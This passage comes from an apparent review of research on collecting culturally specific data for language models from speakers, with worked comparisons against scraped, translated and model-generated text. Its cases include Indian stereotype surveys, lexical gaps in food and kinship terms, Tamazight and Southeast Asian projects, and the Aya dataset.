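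Dev and colleagues also compared the datasets on 17 state identities that appear in both SPICE and the earlier datasets. The earlier datasets had 33 stereotypes about them combined, and SPICE added over 140. This comparison probably overstates the survey's advantage, partly because the language-model dataset covered many countries. Annotators had also vetted the 33 stereotypes, while SPICE keeps what the students wrote and records how many of them wrote it. Some of the 140 may therefore be one person's opinion. Even the familiar idea that Gujaratis are business people came from just 24 students, and only two linked the Mangala caste with barbers.

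Still, the additions included prejudices that models had picked up. Dev and colleagues gave four models pairs of sentences such as "The Punjabi person bought a cake" and "The alcoholic person bought a cake", and counted how often a model wrongly judged that the second followed from the first. With the regional stereotypes in the earlier datasets, this happened in 6% to 9% of pairs. Adding common stereotypes from SPICE raised the figure for every model, from 9.1% to 11.5% for BART and from 7.5% to 16.0% for XLNet. The older lists had therefore understated the prejudice in these four models, but all four date from 2019 or 2020, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

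The choice of students limited what the survey could find. Over 92% of them were aged 18 to 24, and the stereotypes are all in English, which Dev and colleagues call a major limitation. Public universities reserve places for disadvantaged castes, but only 10% of respondents said they belonged to the Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes, which made up about 25% of the population in the 2011 census. The survey also left out the North East, so SPICE contains what students elsewhere said about North Easterners, including a racial slur, but not what North Easterners would have reported themselves. Dev and colleagues recommend using such surveys alongside machine-generated lists.

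### Food terms in two pairs of languages

The builders of the Universal Knowledge Core, the database that records lexical gaps, have used volunteers to look for more of them. *Crowdsourcing Lexical Diversity* compared food terms in English and Arabic, and in Indonesian and Banjarese, a language of southern Borneo. The 36 volunteers were native speakers of the target language who also knew the source language. Each volunteer saw a word with its definition and decided whether the target language had an equivalent. If so, they picked it from a list or typed it in; otherwise, the software recorded a gap. The researchers then ran the comparison in the other direction with the words that were still unmatched.

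Volunteers worked in groups of three. The team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The team reassigned any task that scored below 0.70, and a language expert settled the remaining disagreements. The table also shows how GPT-4 did on a sample of 50 terms in each direction.

| Direction | Terms | Gaps | Words added to the target list | Average agreement, by group | GPT-4 accuracy |
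|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Arabic | 2,364 | 1,532 | 100 | 0.81–0.86 | 42% |
| Arabic to English | 906 | 608 | 49 | 0.82–0.88 | 18% |
| Indonesian to Banjarese | 1,448 | 750 | 43 | 0.83–0.84 | 8% |
| Banjarese to Indonesian | 330 | 201 | 30 | 0.83 | 40% |

The number of gaps depends heavily on the word lists. The instructions give "ham sandwich" as an example of a gap in Arabic, and a long English list can include many such terms. The team began with 1,448 Indonesian terms but only 812 Banjarese ones, so it was likely to find more gaps in Banjarese. A small language can appear to lack words that it has but that nobody has written down.

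The team also calculated how much food vocabulary each pair shares, and got 27.4% for English and Arabic and 25.9% for Indonesian and Banjarese. The formula divides the shared terms by the sum of the two vocabularies, so even identical vocabularies would score only 50%. The ranking is hard to believe, because Indonesian and Banjarese both belong to the Malayic group while English and Arabic are unrelated. It probably reflects the word lists used more than the languages themselves.

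Agreement was high partly because the team replaced volunteers whose answers caused too much disagreement. This removes careless volunteers, but it might also remove those from a region that uses a different word.

Volunteers also had little chance to bring in a concept that nobody had recorded. The team built the Banjarese list from Wikipedia, Wiktionary and other existing text. Volunteers could add a Banjarese word only as the equivalent of an Indonesian one, so they couldn't add a Banjarese dish that was missing from both lists. The paper recommends fieldwork with native speakers as a neglected way to collect words in languages with few records.

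### Relatives missing from a worldwide database

Khalilia, Bella and colleagues (2023) gave speakers more freedom in a smaller study, *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects*. They recruited one speaker for each of seven Arabic dialects and three languages of Indonesia (Indonesian, Javanese and Banjarese). Each speaker went through 184 kinship concepts from the Universal Knowledge Core and entered a word for each or marked a gap, with help from dictionaries and search engines. Speakers could also propose concepts that weren't on the list. Experts then checked the answers and sent doubtful ones back.

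The ten speakers recorded 1,619 gaps, which is 88% of the possible answers. The share is high mostly because the list gathers distinctions from hundreds of languages, and any one language makes only a fraction of them. The 22 concepts that speakers added are more interesting, because they extended a list based on 699 languages by 12%. All seven Arabic dialects have a term for a "breastfeeding brother", someone nursed by the same woman. Banjarese has separate words for a parent's eldest sibling, *julak*, and second eldest, *gulu*.

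Khishigsuren and colleagues had already asked Arabic speakers to check the database's sibling terms, but only by confirming, correcting or filling in entries for a fixed set of concepts. The "breastfeeding brother" came up only when researchers invited additions. The students in Dev and colleagues' study also supplied new stereotypes once they could write their own. Involving speakers may therefore add little to coverage if outsiders have already decided the possible answers.

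A good dictionary could have supplied some of the 22 concepts. Ten of the 19 Arabic additions exist in Modern Standard Arabic, and the Banjarese speaker confirmed *gulu* in a published dictionary. In those cases, the speakers contributed the knowledge that the word existed and belonged on the list. The other nine Arabic additions are specific to dialects, and most are Egyptian words with Ottoman Turkish origins.

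The dialects differed more than Khalilia and colleagues had expected. Egyptian has words for the most kinship concepts, and only 47% of those concepts have a word in all seven dialects, so a single entry for "Arabic" would misdescribe many speakers. But the study had only one speaker per dialect, so a dialect's vocabulary can't be separated from one person's. All seven Arabic speakers also had at least a master's degree. Mistakes were uncommon but varied by dialect, with reviewers rejecting none of the Palestinian or Gulf words and 4 of the 28 Algerian ones. They usually happened because the speaker had misunderstood a definition written in standard Arabic or English.

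### When existing records are enough

Khishigsuren and colleagues' 2022 database shows how much researchers can learn without asking many speakers. Murdock's ethnographic records supplied 26,850 of its 37,370 gaps, while only 444, about 1%, came directly from speakers. In the eight languages where the team could test its rules for inferring gaps from Wiktionary, the rules found 85% of the gaps that speakers recognised. Interviewing speakers of all 699 languages would have cost far more, and for many kinship terms it would have confirmed what Murdock had already recorded.

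Those records also depend on speakers, who explained their families to anthropologists, and the records cover only what the anthropologists asked about. The data the team took from Murdock did not cover cousins, nephews or nieces, so the finished database covers uncles and aunts in 625 languages but cousins in only 60. Wiktionary yielded only one kinship word in Kannada and three in Malayalam, too few for the rules to work, although tens of millions of people speak each language. Speakers of those two languages supplied 123 words and 259 gaps, over half of everything speakers contributed.

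New participation therefore seems most useful where records are thin or nobody has asked the relevant question. For a well-studied subject such as kinship, a team could infer what it can from the records and have speakers check a sample. Speakers could then spend most of their time on dialects, missing words and open questions about what the list leaves out. Stereotypes and food probably need more participation from the start, since no equivalent of Murdock's survey covers them and both change faster than words for relatives.

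### What the same money might find by other means

None of these studies gave another method the same budget. Payments for SPICE totaled at least 655,000 rupees, roughly $8,000 at the time, and Dev and colleagues do not compare this with the cost of the earlier datasets. The same money could have paid annotators to check many more machine-generated stereotypes, which would probably have turned up some of the 140 additions.

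*Crowdsourcing Lexical Diversity* comes closest to a direct comparison because it tests GPT-4. The model often gave a literal translation where it should have reported that no equivalent word existed, or chose the wrong word. For example, it translated the Banjarese word for turmeric as *jahe*, Indonesian for ginger. The paper concludes that crowdsourcing does significantly better for low-resource languages.

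However, the test was hard on the model. The team chose terms that it describes as specific to the source language, which are probably the most difficult, and did not report the volunteers' accuracy on the same terms. Three of the four people who marked the answers belonged to the research team. They marked "kibbeh" wrong on the grounds that English dictionaries lack the word, but Merriam-Webster's includes it. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do much better.

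A fairer test would spend equal sums on an open survey, a search of dictionaries and ethnographies, and a current model, with speakers checking the model's suggestions. Other speakers would then judge the pooled results without knowing which method produced each one, and the researchers would count the valid concepts that only one method found. The answer would probably vary by language. A current model may list most Indian stereotypes that students can think of, since so much text about India is online, but it has far less text to draw on for Banjarese words for an aunt.

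### Who takes part

Students and graduates gave most of the answers about stereotypes, food and relatives, and a project open to everyone can end up with a similar group. *Awal* (Öktem and Boudichat, 2025) describes an attempt to collect data in Tamazight, or Berber, which over 40 million people speak in several varieties across North Africa and abroad. Three organisations in Catalonia, where more than 100,000 speakers live, launched the project in 2024. On its website, people translate sentences, check one another's work and earn points for what they type. They can write any variety in Latin letters or in Tifinagh, the official script in Morocco, and record speech through Mozilla's Common Voice.

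After about eighteen months, 286 people had registered with the project, but only 66 had contributed translations. It had collected 6,421 sentence pairs, over half of them from its launch weekend, and three hours of speech. Vavanagi had more translators and almost twice as many pairs, although its language, Hula, has only about 10,000 speakers. Vavanagi's existing WhatsApp group and prize fund may have mattered more than the number of speakers.

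Most of Awal's contributions came from academics, linguists and activists. Members of the public often welcomed the project but doubted that their writing was good enough. Most had never had a chance to learn the Tifinagh script. Even people who regularly wrote to their families in Tamazight, using Latin letters, thought this writing was unsuitable for a public dataset. Many told workshop organisers that they "don't write correctly" or didn't know the standard form.

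This affects which kinds of Tamazight enter the data. Academics advised the project not to label dialects, because they consider the written language already unified, but many speakers abroad learned Tamazight at home and don't know the standard. Everyday speech also includes words borrowed from Moroccan Arabic or, outside North Africa, from the local language. Finding Tamazight replacements takes expert knowledge, so text by linguists and activists may contain fewer borrowings than most people use. Öktem and Boudichat noticed that elderly women abroad kept more of the older dialect forms than younger speakers did. A website that asks people to type seems a poor way to reach those women, and the project is considering audio contributions.

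The organisers' location mattered as well. They promoted Awal mainly in Catalan, which limited its reach in Morocco and among speakers in France and Belgium. Catalan and Spanish account for 53% of the sentence pairs, and French and Moroccan Arabic together for only 12%. Öktem and Boudichat recommend concentrating on academics and activists to collect more data, while helping other speakers gain confidence in writing. This would probably produce text faster, but it would still come from a small and unusual group of speakers until more of the public joins in.

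*Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that Google Research ran with Makerere University in Uganda and researchers in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria. The team recruited experts, including nurses, teachers, lawyers and pastors, to write queries that were likely to draw a harmful answer from a model. It trained 259 people, and 155 of them wrote the 8,091 queries in the dataset. An app unlocked the writing task after the training and warned people if a query was too similar to an earlier one.

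Some of the queries contain concepts that a foreign test writer would be unlikely to think of. Examples from Malawi include the *malombo* healing dance and *kulowa kufa*, a custom of widow inheritance. An example from Uganda is the belief that brushing the teeth with charcoal prevents chronic disease. Rashid and colleagues suggest that such concepts may be rare in datasets other than encyclopaedic sources such as Wikipedia, but they do not test this by searching other datasets or asking a model to write similar queries.

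Participation brought in fewer languages than the project's publicity implies. Google's *New milestones in our journey to build inclusive and helpful AI* mentions queries in "seven African languages", but one is English, which accounts for over 60% of the queries. The English queries were mostly about formal subjects such as health, education and law, while queries in the other six languages, which include Akan, Igbo and Luganda, dealt more with work, religion and social customs. Encouraging people to write in their own languages might have brought in more everyday concepts, although the writers' different professions could also explain the pattern.

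By 2026 the project had grown to 213 experts, 10,044 queries and a sixth country, South Africa, but it still had seven languages. Rashid, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues (2026) report in *Amplifying Global Voices* that a safety classifier developed with the data detected culturally unsafe queries with 75% accuracy, compared with 32% for Google's basic Gemma model. The queries clearly included material that Gemma did not handle well, but this comparison can't show whether machine-generated queries would have helped as much.

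Google plans to extend the method to Brazil and India, according to Google Research's post about the pilot, *Amplify Initiative*. Recruitment may be difficult there too. In Africa, experienced professionals were often too busy to take part, so the team recruited younger ones with advanced degrees and at least three years of work experience. They were easier to find, but their queries were of slightly lower quality because they knew less about how their fields work in practice. The team still wants more experienced people and expects it may have to change what it pays.

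## Is text written by speakers better than scraped, translated or generated text?

Paying experienced speakers more makes sense only if they write better text than a developer could scrape, translate or generate for less. Several teams have compared these methods since 2023, mostly in languages of Indonesia. Text written by speakers does best on local knowledge and in languages that models handle poorly. In better-resourced languages, models trained on translated or generated text often match or beat those trained on other text on standard tests, though some of those tests closely resemble the translated text.

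### Wikipedia, translations and new paragraphs in Indonesia

For *NusaWrites*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2023) paid native speakers to produce text in 12 local languages of Indonesia. The speakers translated 72,444 sentences, mostly from Indonesian tweets and hotel reviews. They also wrote 57,409 paragraphs of at least 100 words on set topics such as food, sport and sadness. The team compared both collections with Wikipedia in Javanese, Sundanese, Minangkabau, Madurese and Buginese. The team had no Buginese translations because it found only one eligible speaker willing to take part.

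The first comparison was of lexical diversity, or how varied the vocabulary is. Dividing the number of different words by the total number of words penalises long texts, which inevitably repeat themselves. One of the team's three measures avoids this by sliding a 20-word window through the text:

lexical diversity = average over all windows of (different words in the window ÷ 20)

The three methods scored almost the same in Javanese and Sundanese. Translations were slightly ahead in those two languages and in Madurese, and Wikipedia was slightly ahead in Minangkabau. The new paragraphs scored clearly higher only in Buginese, where many Wikipedia articles are short and repeat the same boilerplate. Even there, a single person may have written all 1,000 of the new paragraphs. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that paragraphs written by native speakers are superior in lexical diversity.

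Next, the team trained a very small language model, with about 5.5 million parameters, on each collection and measured how well it predicted new text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next)

A perplexity of 50 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Models trained on the translations or the new paragraphs did much better than those trained on Wikipedia. With equal amounts of text, models trained on the translations did slightly better than those trained on the paragraphs.

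The test text probably favoured the translated collection. It consisted of social media posts and online reviews that people had translated from Indonesian, so it resembled that collection in subject and was also translated. Cahyawijaya and colleagues acknowledge the similarity in subject. A test made of newly written paragraphs might have favoured the other collection.

The third measure was the share of words borrowed from English, which the team used as a sign of cultural relevance. Loan words made up about 0.1% of the paragraphs and 1% of the translations, compared with 5% to 15% of Wikipedia in Minangkabau, Sundanese and Buginese. But the team had told the paragraph writers to use only the local language, except for names, which would lower the share whatever they wrote about. Encyclopaedia articles also need more scientific terms than paragraphs about daily life. The paragraphs and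 translations both used everyday local words such as *angkot*, a shared minibus, more often than Wikipedia did, which is better evidence that they reflect local life.

Taken together, these results favour commissioned text over Wikipedia. They don't establish that speakers should write paragraphs instead of translating sentences.

### Questions by speakers and by GPT-4 Turbo

*Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues, 2024) compared multiple-choice questions written in Indonesian and Sundanese by speakers with those written by OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 Turbo. Both worked from the same 750 concepts, in categories such as food and history. For another set, GPT-4 Turbo adapted existing English questions to Indonesian culture, and Google Translate translated the results into Sundanese. The team then checked samples of the machine-made questions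 and counted even typing mistakes as errors.

| How the questions were made | Error-free, Indonesian | Error-free, Sundanese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo adapted English questions | 75% | 15% |
| GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions from the concepts | 69% | 51% |

More than half the faulty new questions in Indonesian had only typos or similar mistakes. The errors in Sundanese were more serious. Translation errors affected 41% of the adapted questions, and 32% of the new questions had answer options in the wrong language.

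Adaptation also narrowed the range of subjects. GPT-4 Turbo sensibly changed "snow" to volcanic ashfall in one question, but its most common replacement by far was the Komodo dragon, which it substituted for a beaver, among other things. As with the UPDESH data for Indian languages, starting from local material seems better than adapting English material, at least for the language with less text.

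Putri and colleagues give no error rate for the speakers' questions, so the table does not compare machines with people. Other annotators had already checked those questions and sent faulty ones back for correction. The evidence that speakers did better comes from what they asked about. For the concept *kerupuk*, or crackers, a speaker asked about a kind called *kerupuk rambak*, while GPT-4 Turbo asked what crackers are usually made of. Speakers also used 8,596 different words to the model's 6,677, but they had written a third more questions, which would account for some of the difference.

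Language models generally did better on GPT-4 Turbo's questions than on those written by speakers. This is consistent with speakers drawing on less widely known facts. It may also mean that models are good at answering the kind of question a model would write.

### Newer models in Javanese and Sundanese

GPT-4 Turbo is now old, and later models have done better in the same region. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages*, Pranida, Genadi and Koto (2025) had six models write short stories in Javanese and Sundanese, each with one sensible ending and one wrong one. Speakers wrote stories on the same 12 topics. For a third set, speakers corrected Google Translate's translations of Indonesian stories and replaced names and foods with local ones. Two native speakers then judged 50 stories from each source. The table shows the share that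 both judges accepted for four of the models, the stories speakers wrote and the corrected translations.

| Source | Sundanese, correct | Sundanese, culturally relevant | Javanese, correct | Javanese, culturally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 100% | 96% | 100% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 96% | 96% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86% | 92% | 92% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 70% | 54% | 44% |
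| Mixtral 8x7B | 0% | 4% | 0% | 6% |
| Translation corrected by speakers | 100% | 14% | 100% | 18% |

GPT-4o and Claude matched the speakers on cultural relevance but made more mistakes. The speakers' perfect scores slightly overstate their reliability, because the team had already discarded any story if a second speaker couldn't identify its sensible ending. This check removed 12% of the Javanese stories and 1% of the Sundanese ones. GPT-4o's Javanese stories may therefore have been about as reliable as the speakers' were before the check.

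The models' prompts included a list of cultural topics and examples that the team had translated by hand and adapted to local customs. These examples mentioned customs such as *sawéran*, a ritual at Sundanese weddings, so the results don't show what the models would have written without this help.

After correction, the translated stories read fluently but were rarely about anything Javanese or Sundanese, because changing details such as the name of a dish left their subjects the same.

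Pranida and colleagues also trained XLM-R to pick the right ending. It was correct 72.7% of the time after training on GPT-4o's stories and 69.4% after training on uncorrected translations. Training on translations worked as well or better on the translated part of the test, but worse on the part written by speakers. GPT-4o's stories had an advantage there because they followed the same list of topics as the speakers' stories. The team kept all of the speakers' stories for testing, so it couldn't find out whether training on them would have worked better still.

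### Languages that models barely know

Javanese has over 80 million speakers, so success in Javanese is weak evidence about small languages. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of three recent models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini) in six Southeast Asian languages, including Hitu, from eastern Indonesia.

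Each model wrote texts with three amounts of help. At first it had only a topic. Then the team added three examples by a native speaker, and finally a list of 300 dictionary words to draw on. The list mixed common words with rarer ones related to a single topic, so that the model could combine them sensibly. Two native speakers of each language rated the fluency of the results from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for paragraphs:

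| Language | Topic only | With examples | With examples and dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Vietnamese | 4.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Javanese | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Minangkabau | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Acehnese | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Hitu | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The models needed no help to write Indonesian, but when given only a topic, they mostly failed to write Hitu at all. In that condition, 84% of their words were missing from the Hitu dictionary, though it has only 1,347 entries, so some of those words may have been genuine. The Hitu paragraphs improved considerably when the models were also given examples and dictionary words, but they were still poor. The speakers' own paragraphs were not rated for comparison. All three models are budget versions, so more expensive ones might do better.

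Dictionary words made the results worse in Vietnamese and Javanese. The Vietnamese dictionary lacked some everyday words, so the models used correct but unusual ones. The Javanese dictionary mainly represented the variety spoken in Yogyakarta. The team's annotator spoke a different dialect and found some of the words unfamiliar, although they were all real.

A model would not have been a good substitute for the raters either. Sinanta and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to score the same texts. In Indonesian, its scores differed from the speakers' by only 0.12 points on average, but it scored the Hitu texts 1.2 points higher than speakers did, and its ranking of them correlated only weakly with the speakers' ranking (0.15). Developers are most likely to rely on an automatic judge in languages like Hitu, where speakers are hard to find.

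### Generated text against translations and web pages

Some comparisons of synthetic data with translations also rely entirely on ratings by models. Patil, Inamdar and colleagues (2025), in *Regional Tiny Stories*, trained very small models to write children's stories in Indian languages. For Hindi, they had 1.8 million stories machine-translated from English and 2.2 million that GPT-4o mini wrote directly in Hindi. GPT-4o rated stories by 54-million-parameter models on qualities such as grammar, creativity and completeness. The model trained on synthetic stories scored 8.16 out of 10, and the one trained on translations scored 6.39.

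Patil and colleagues suggest that the translations brought in foreign names and unnatural phrasing. That is plausible, but no person rated the stories, and GPT-4o may have given higher scores to writing that resembled the output of the smaller model in its family. The difference in scores is probably too large for this bias to explain fully. The study had no speaker-written stories, so it ranks two kinds of machine-made text without showing how good either is.

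*BhashaKritika* (2025) compares synthetic text with web text in Indian languages. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of web text, then trained one copy on the same text three more times and another on synthetic text. The copy trained on synthetic text scored the same or slightly better on five of six tests, and the researchers concluded that synthetic text can be a viable substitute where web text is limited.

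The scores don't support much of a conclusion, because both versions did about as well as they would have done by guessing:

| Test | Web text | Synthetic text | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions with four options | 23.5% | 23.6% | 25% |
| Choosing the likelier cause or effect from two | 50.9% | 51.2% | 50% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another | 33.0% | 33.9% | 33% |

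A test that neither model can do will show no difference between them, whatever the quality of their training text. The comparison also slightly favoured synthetic text, because the model given synthetic text was trained on new material while the other was trained on the same pages again.

### Pretraining on translated and native text

The largest comparison of translated and native text is a European study, *MultiSynt/MT* (2026). Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues translated about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages. They trained each model, with about two billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of either translated or native text, meaning web pages already in the language. People wrote most native web text, but nobody commissioned or checked it, and some of it is probably machine-translated.

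On standard tests, averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, models trained on 28 billion tokens of translated text matched models trained on 100 billion tokens of native text. With 100 billion tokens of translated text, models scored about 15% higher than those trained on the same amount of native text.

The results were different for Norwegian. The team trained two models on native Norwegian text and two on translations, then tested them on tasks people had created in Norwegian. In both written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, the native-text models did better throughout training at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster NRK. They also scored higher on average across all 33 task versions. The translated-text models did better later in training on Norwegian adaptations of two English tests, one of common sense and one of elementary science.

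There are at least three reasons why standard tests might favour translated text:

- **Similar subjects.** Many of these tests are themselves translations from English. For each test question, the team found the 20 training documents closest to it in meaning. For one set of school science questions, 82% of these were translations, when equal coverage would have given 50%.
- **Better source pages.** The English documents had come through a strict quality filter that the native text had not. Idahl and colleagues accept that this could explain the whole gain, with translation itself contributing nothing.
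- **Multiple choice.** As with words for relatives, picking the right option is easier than writing well. In Swedish, models trained on the output of three different translation systems got almost identical test scores, although human raters elsewhere in the study had found clear differences in quality between the systems.

The team had DeepSeek V3.1 judge how fluently each model continued a sentence, and it rated the translated-text models at least as fluent as the native-text ones. In blind comparisons, however, people more often preferred the native-text model in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and the translated-text models only in Bokmål. This preference is tentative because there were only 482 votes, about half of them in Swedish, but it is another reason not to rely on a model to judge which text is more natural.

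A strictly filtered native collection might beat the translations, but smaller languages would have very little text left after filtering. Developers can also use both kinds of text in turn. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, trained small models on text translated from English into Indonesian and Tamil, then on native text. These models beat models trained only on the same amount of native text. In Tamil they even beat a model trained on 5 billion native tokens, though they had seen at most half as many. Translated text seems to teach a model a good deal, which native text then refines.

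It is less clear that this would work for the languages that need it most. *MultiSynt/MT* has 182 times as much Maltese as the largest comparable native collection, and 153 times as much Irish, but the team did not train and test models in either language. For Hitu, machine translation good enough to make training text is probably a long way off.

### Photographs from Southeast Asia

*Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to compare images from contributors, web crawling and generation. It presents SEA-VL, a collection of pictures of food, landmarks, traditions and daily life from 11 countries. Contributors sent in photographs they had taken, with captions in English and their own language, and at least two people checked each one.

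For the crawled part, software compared about 1.28 billion web images with pictures that earlier projects had chosen as culturally relevant. It kept about 1.7 million close matches and then removed duplicates. Finally, the team tried four image generators.

| | Contributors | Crawling | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | about 10,000 | about 1.27 million | samples only |
| Time | 85 days | 4 days | – |
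| Culturally relevant | at least 89% | about 85% | – |
| Correctness, out of 3 | close to 3 | close to 3 | below 1.5 |
| Caption quality, out of 3 | 2.94 | 2.42 | – |

Crawling was far faster and almost as accurate. The four-percentage-point difference may not mean much, because validators scored every contributed photograph, while the crawled figure comes from small samples. The team recommends crawling for large training sets and contributors for difficult tests, and advises against generated images where culture matters. Image generators have changed quickly since then, so that last advice may be out of date.

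The captions are better evidence for using contributors, who supplied text that crawling and automatic captioning could not. The software could describe crawled pictures reasonably well in English, but its captions in local languages were so poor that the team gave up on them.

Contributors submitted far more photographs from Indonesia and Singapore than from Myanmar, Laos or Cambodia. The team says people's own snapshots may also favour popular, modern customs. Reaching rural areas would have required local representatives and much more money.

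### What each method costs

None of these teams gave every method the same budget, but several published enough to estimate their spending. *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* reports that the speakers' 2,997 questions cost over $3,000, or about $1 each. The Javanese and Sundanese stories cost much less. Four speakers wrote 1,200 stories and corrected 1,000 translations for about $300 in total. Each earned 1.25 million rupiah, roughly $80, for about eight days of work.

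Much of the difference in cost is probably due to pay rates. Putri and colleagues paid more than the South Korean minimum wage, while Pranida and colleagues based their pay on the Indonesian one. The annotators who wrote questions also each answered 1,250 questions written by other people. The cost of human data therefore depends partly on what researchers think writers should earn.

Machine translation costs far less per word than text written by speakers, but it is still expensive at scale. *MultiSynt/MT* used large language models to produce some 2.25 trillion tokens of translation, which took about 3.1 million GPU-hours and 1.38 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. This is roughly 700,000 tokens per GPU-hour. If a GPU-hour cost $2, a dollar would buy about 350,000 translated tokens, compared with one question written by a speaker.

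Smaller translation systems used between 1,200 and 2,600 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each language, while the large models used about 66,000 for each collection they translated. The money saved could pay native speakers to check samples or write new material, which might improve a model more than a better translation of the same English pages.

The machine-made collections also depended on human work that these costs don't include. The crawler needed reference photographs, the story-writing models needed adapted examples, and the Hitu paragraphs needed a dictionary. Only one speaker wrote examples in Hitu, a total of 40 sentences and 5 paragraphs. When a language has very few available writers, using their text to guide a model may achieve more than adding it to a training collection, where so little text would have little effect.

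### Writing text without making the decisions

Speakers can write all the text in a dataset without having any say in its design. For *NusaWrites*, the researchers drew up 20 topics with 20 subtopics each, set the minimum length and decided which words were acceptable. The writers of the Indonesian and Sundanese questions worked from the researchers' concepts, and reviewers taught them what counted as common sense. The Javanese and Sundanese storytellers had to write 50 stories on each of 12 topics. All of these writers would rank near the bottom on the scales of participation.

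Speakers can also control data without writing the original text. In Vavanagi, Hula speakers own the data but translate English sentences. The stories from Java suggest that translated text can be fluent and accurate but contain little about local life, no matter who controls the data.

SEA-VL gave its contributors somewhat more freedom by letting them choose what to photograph. Those who earned enough points became co-authors of the paper, and the points system gave extra weight to countries where the organisers expected few participants. The organisers still wrote the rules, and the study did not test whether letting contributors choose their subjects produced more relevant pictures than a fixed list would have.

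These comparisons therefore measure the value of speakers' knowledge, not of giving them power. Some of the researchers' decisions clearly affected the text. For example, the rule in *NusaWrites* against borrowed words probably made the paragraphs less like ordinary conversation. But speakers might have made the same choice themselves, as Awal's contributors may have done in Tamazight.

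## Do speaker-built data and tests lead to better models?

Text written by speakers may have little effect on a model that learns mostly from other sources, even if the text is fluent and full of local detail. Several projects have trained models on text or speech from volunteers and report that the models improved. But the projects usually added data, money or a newer model at the same time, so it is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from involving speakers. Other projects have asked speakers to write tests, which can't improve a model directly but can show developers what to fix.

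### Who contributed to Aya

Aya was, at its release in 2024, the largest multilingual collection of request-and-answer pairs that fluent speakers had written or edited for fine-tuning. Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, ran the project with volunteers for a year. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered and the project produced 204,114 pairs in 65 languages.

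Contributors wrote new pairs on a website, edited existing ones and rated each other's work. About 68% of the final pairs were new, and 21% were improved versions of other contributors' pairs. The rest were corrections to older datasets, including machine translations.

Volunteers had some influence over the content. Telugu speakers added as many *Sathakams*, a traditional kind of poem, as they could find, and some contributors argued with the coordinators about what counts as a separate language. Wolof speakers contributed so much that the organisers added Wolof to the original list of 101 languages. But the model the developers fine-tuned had not been trained on Wolof, so they left the Wolof data out of the fine-tuning.

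Contributions were uneven. Malagasy speakers supplied 14,597 pairs and Kurdish speakers 79. In 12 of the languages, five or fewer people wrote everything, and a single volunteer wrote all the Zulu. Over two-thirds of the registered users were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men. The average contributor was active on five days. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers started well but withdrew when civil war broke out.

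Contributors gave a thumbs-up to about 81% of Aya's original pairs, compared with 50% for xP3, an older collection that applies templates to existing datasets, for example by adding "Summarise this" to a news article. This is some evidence of quality, but contributors were rating their own community's work. They also tended to prefer longer items, and Aya's answers are much longer than xP3's.

### What Aya's examples did for the model

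In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) used the speakers' pairs to fine-tune mT5, a Google model with 13 billion parameters. The pairs would have made up only 0.7% of the 25 million training examples, so the team repeated each one about 12 times to raise their share to 10%. Machine-translated examples made up 70% of the final mix, so although the project is known for participation, its model was still trained mostly on translations from English.

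The team compared Aya with mT0x, which they had trained from the same Google model on an extended version of xP3. Professional raters in seven languages, all of which the paper classifies as well resourced, preferred Aya's answers about three-quarters of the time. But besides the speakers' pairs, Aya's training included new templates, translations, stricter filtering and answers generated by Cohere's model, so the raters' preference is evidence for the whole mix, not for the pairs alone.

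One experiment varied the proportions. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on four tests, and the translation scores are a version of BLEU.

| Mix | Speaker-written | Templates | Machine-translated | Reasoning | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More speaker-written text | 25% | 30% | 45% | 73.9 | 25.1 | 18.9 |
| More templates | 20% | 50% | 30% | 75.1 | 25.0 | 18.6 |
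| More translation (final model) | 10% | 20% | 70% | 73.9 | 29.1 | 19.0 |

Üstün and colleagues say that the first mix commonly had the lowest average performance, but in their own figures it tied for last place on reasoning and came second on summarisation, question answering and both directions of translation. They suspect that the model overfitted, meaning that it learned the particular examples too closely, after seeing each pair more than 30 times. No mix left out the speakers' pairs, so this experiment is better evidence about the effect of repeating a small dataset than about the value of having one.

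A second experiment came closer to isolating that value. The team added the new templates first, then the translations and finally the speakers' pairs. Open-ended answers improved with each addition, including the speakers' pairs. However, GPT-4 judged these answers. When comparing Aya with mT0x, it had agreed with human raters 70% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another, but those raters had worked only in well-resourced languages. The team also didn't try adding the same amount of other new material, so part of the benefit may have come from greater variety.

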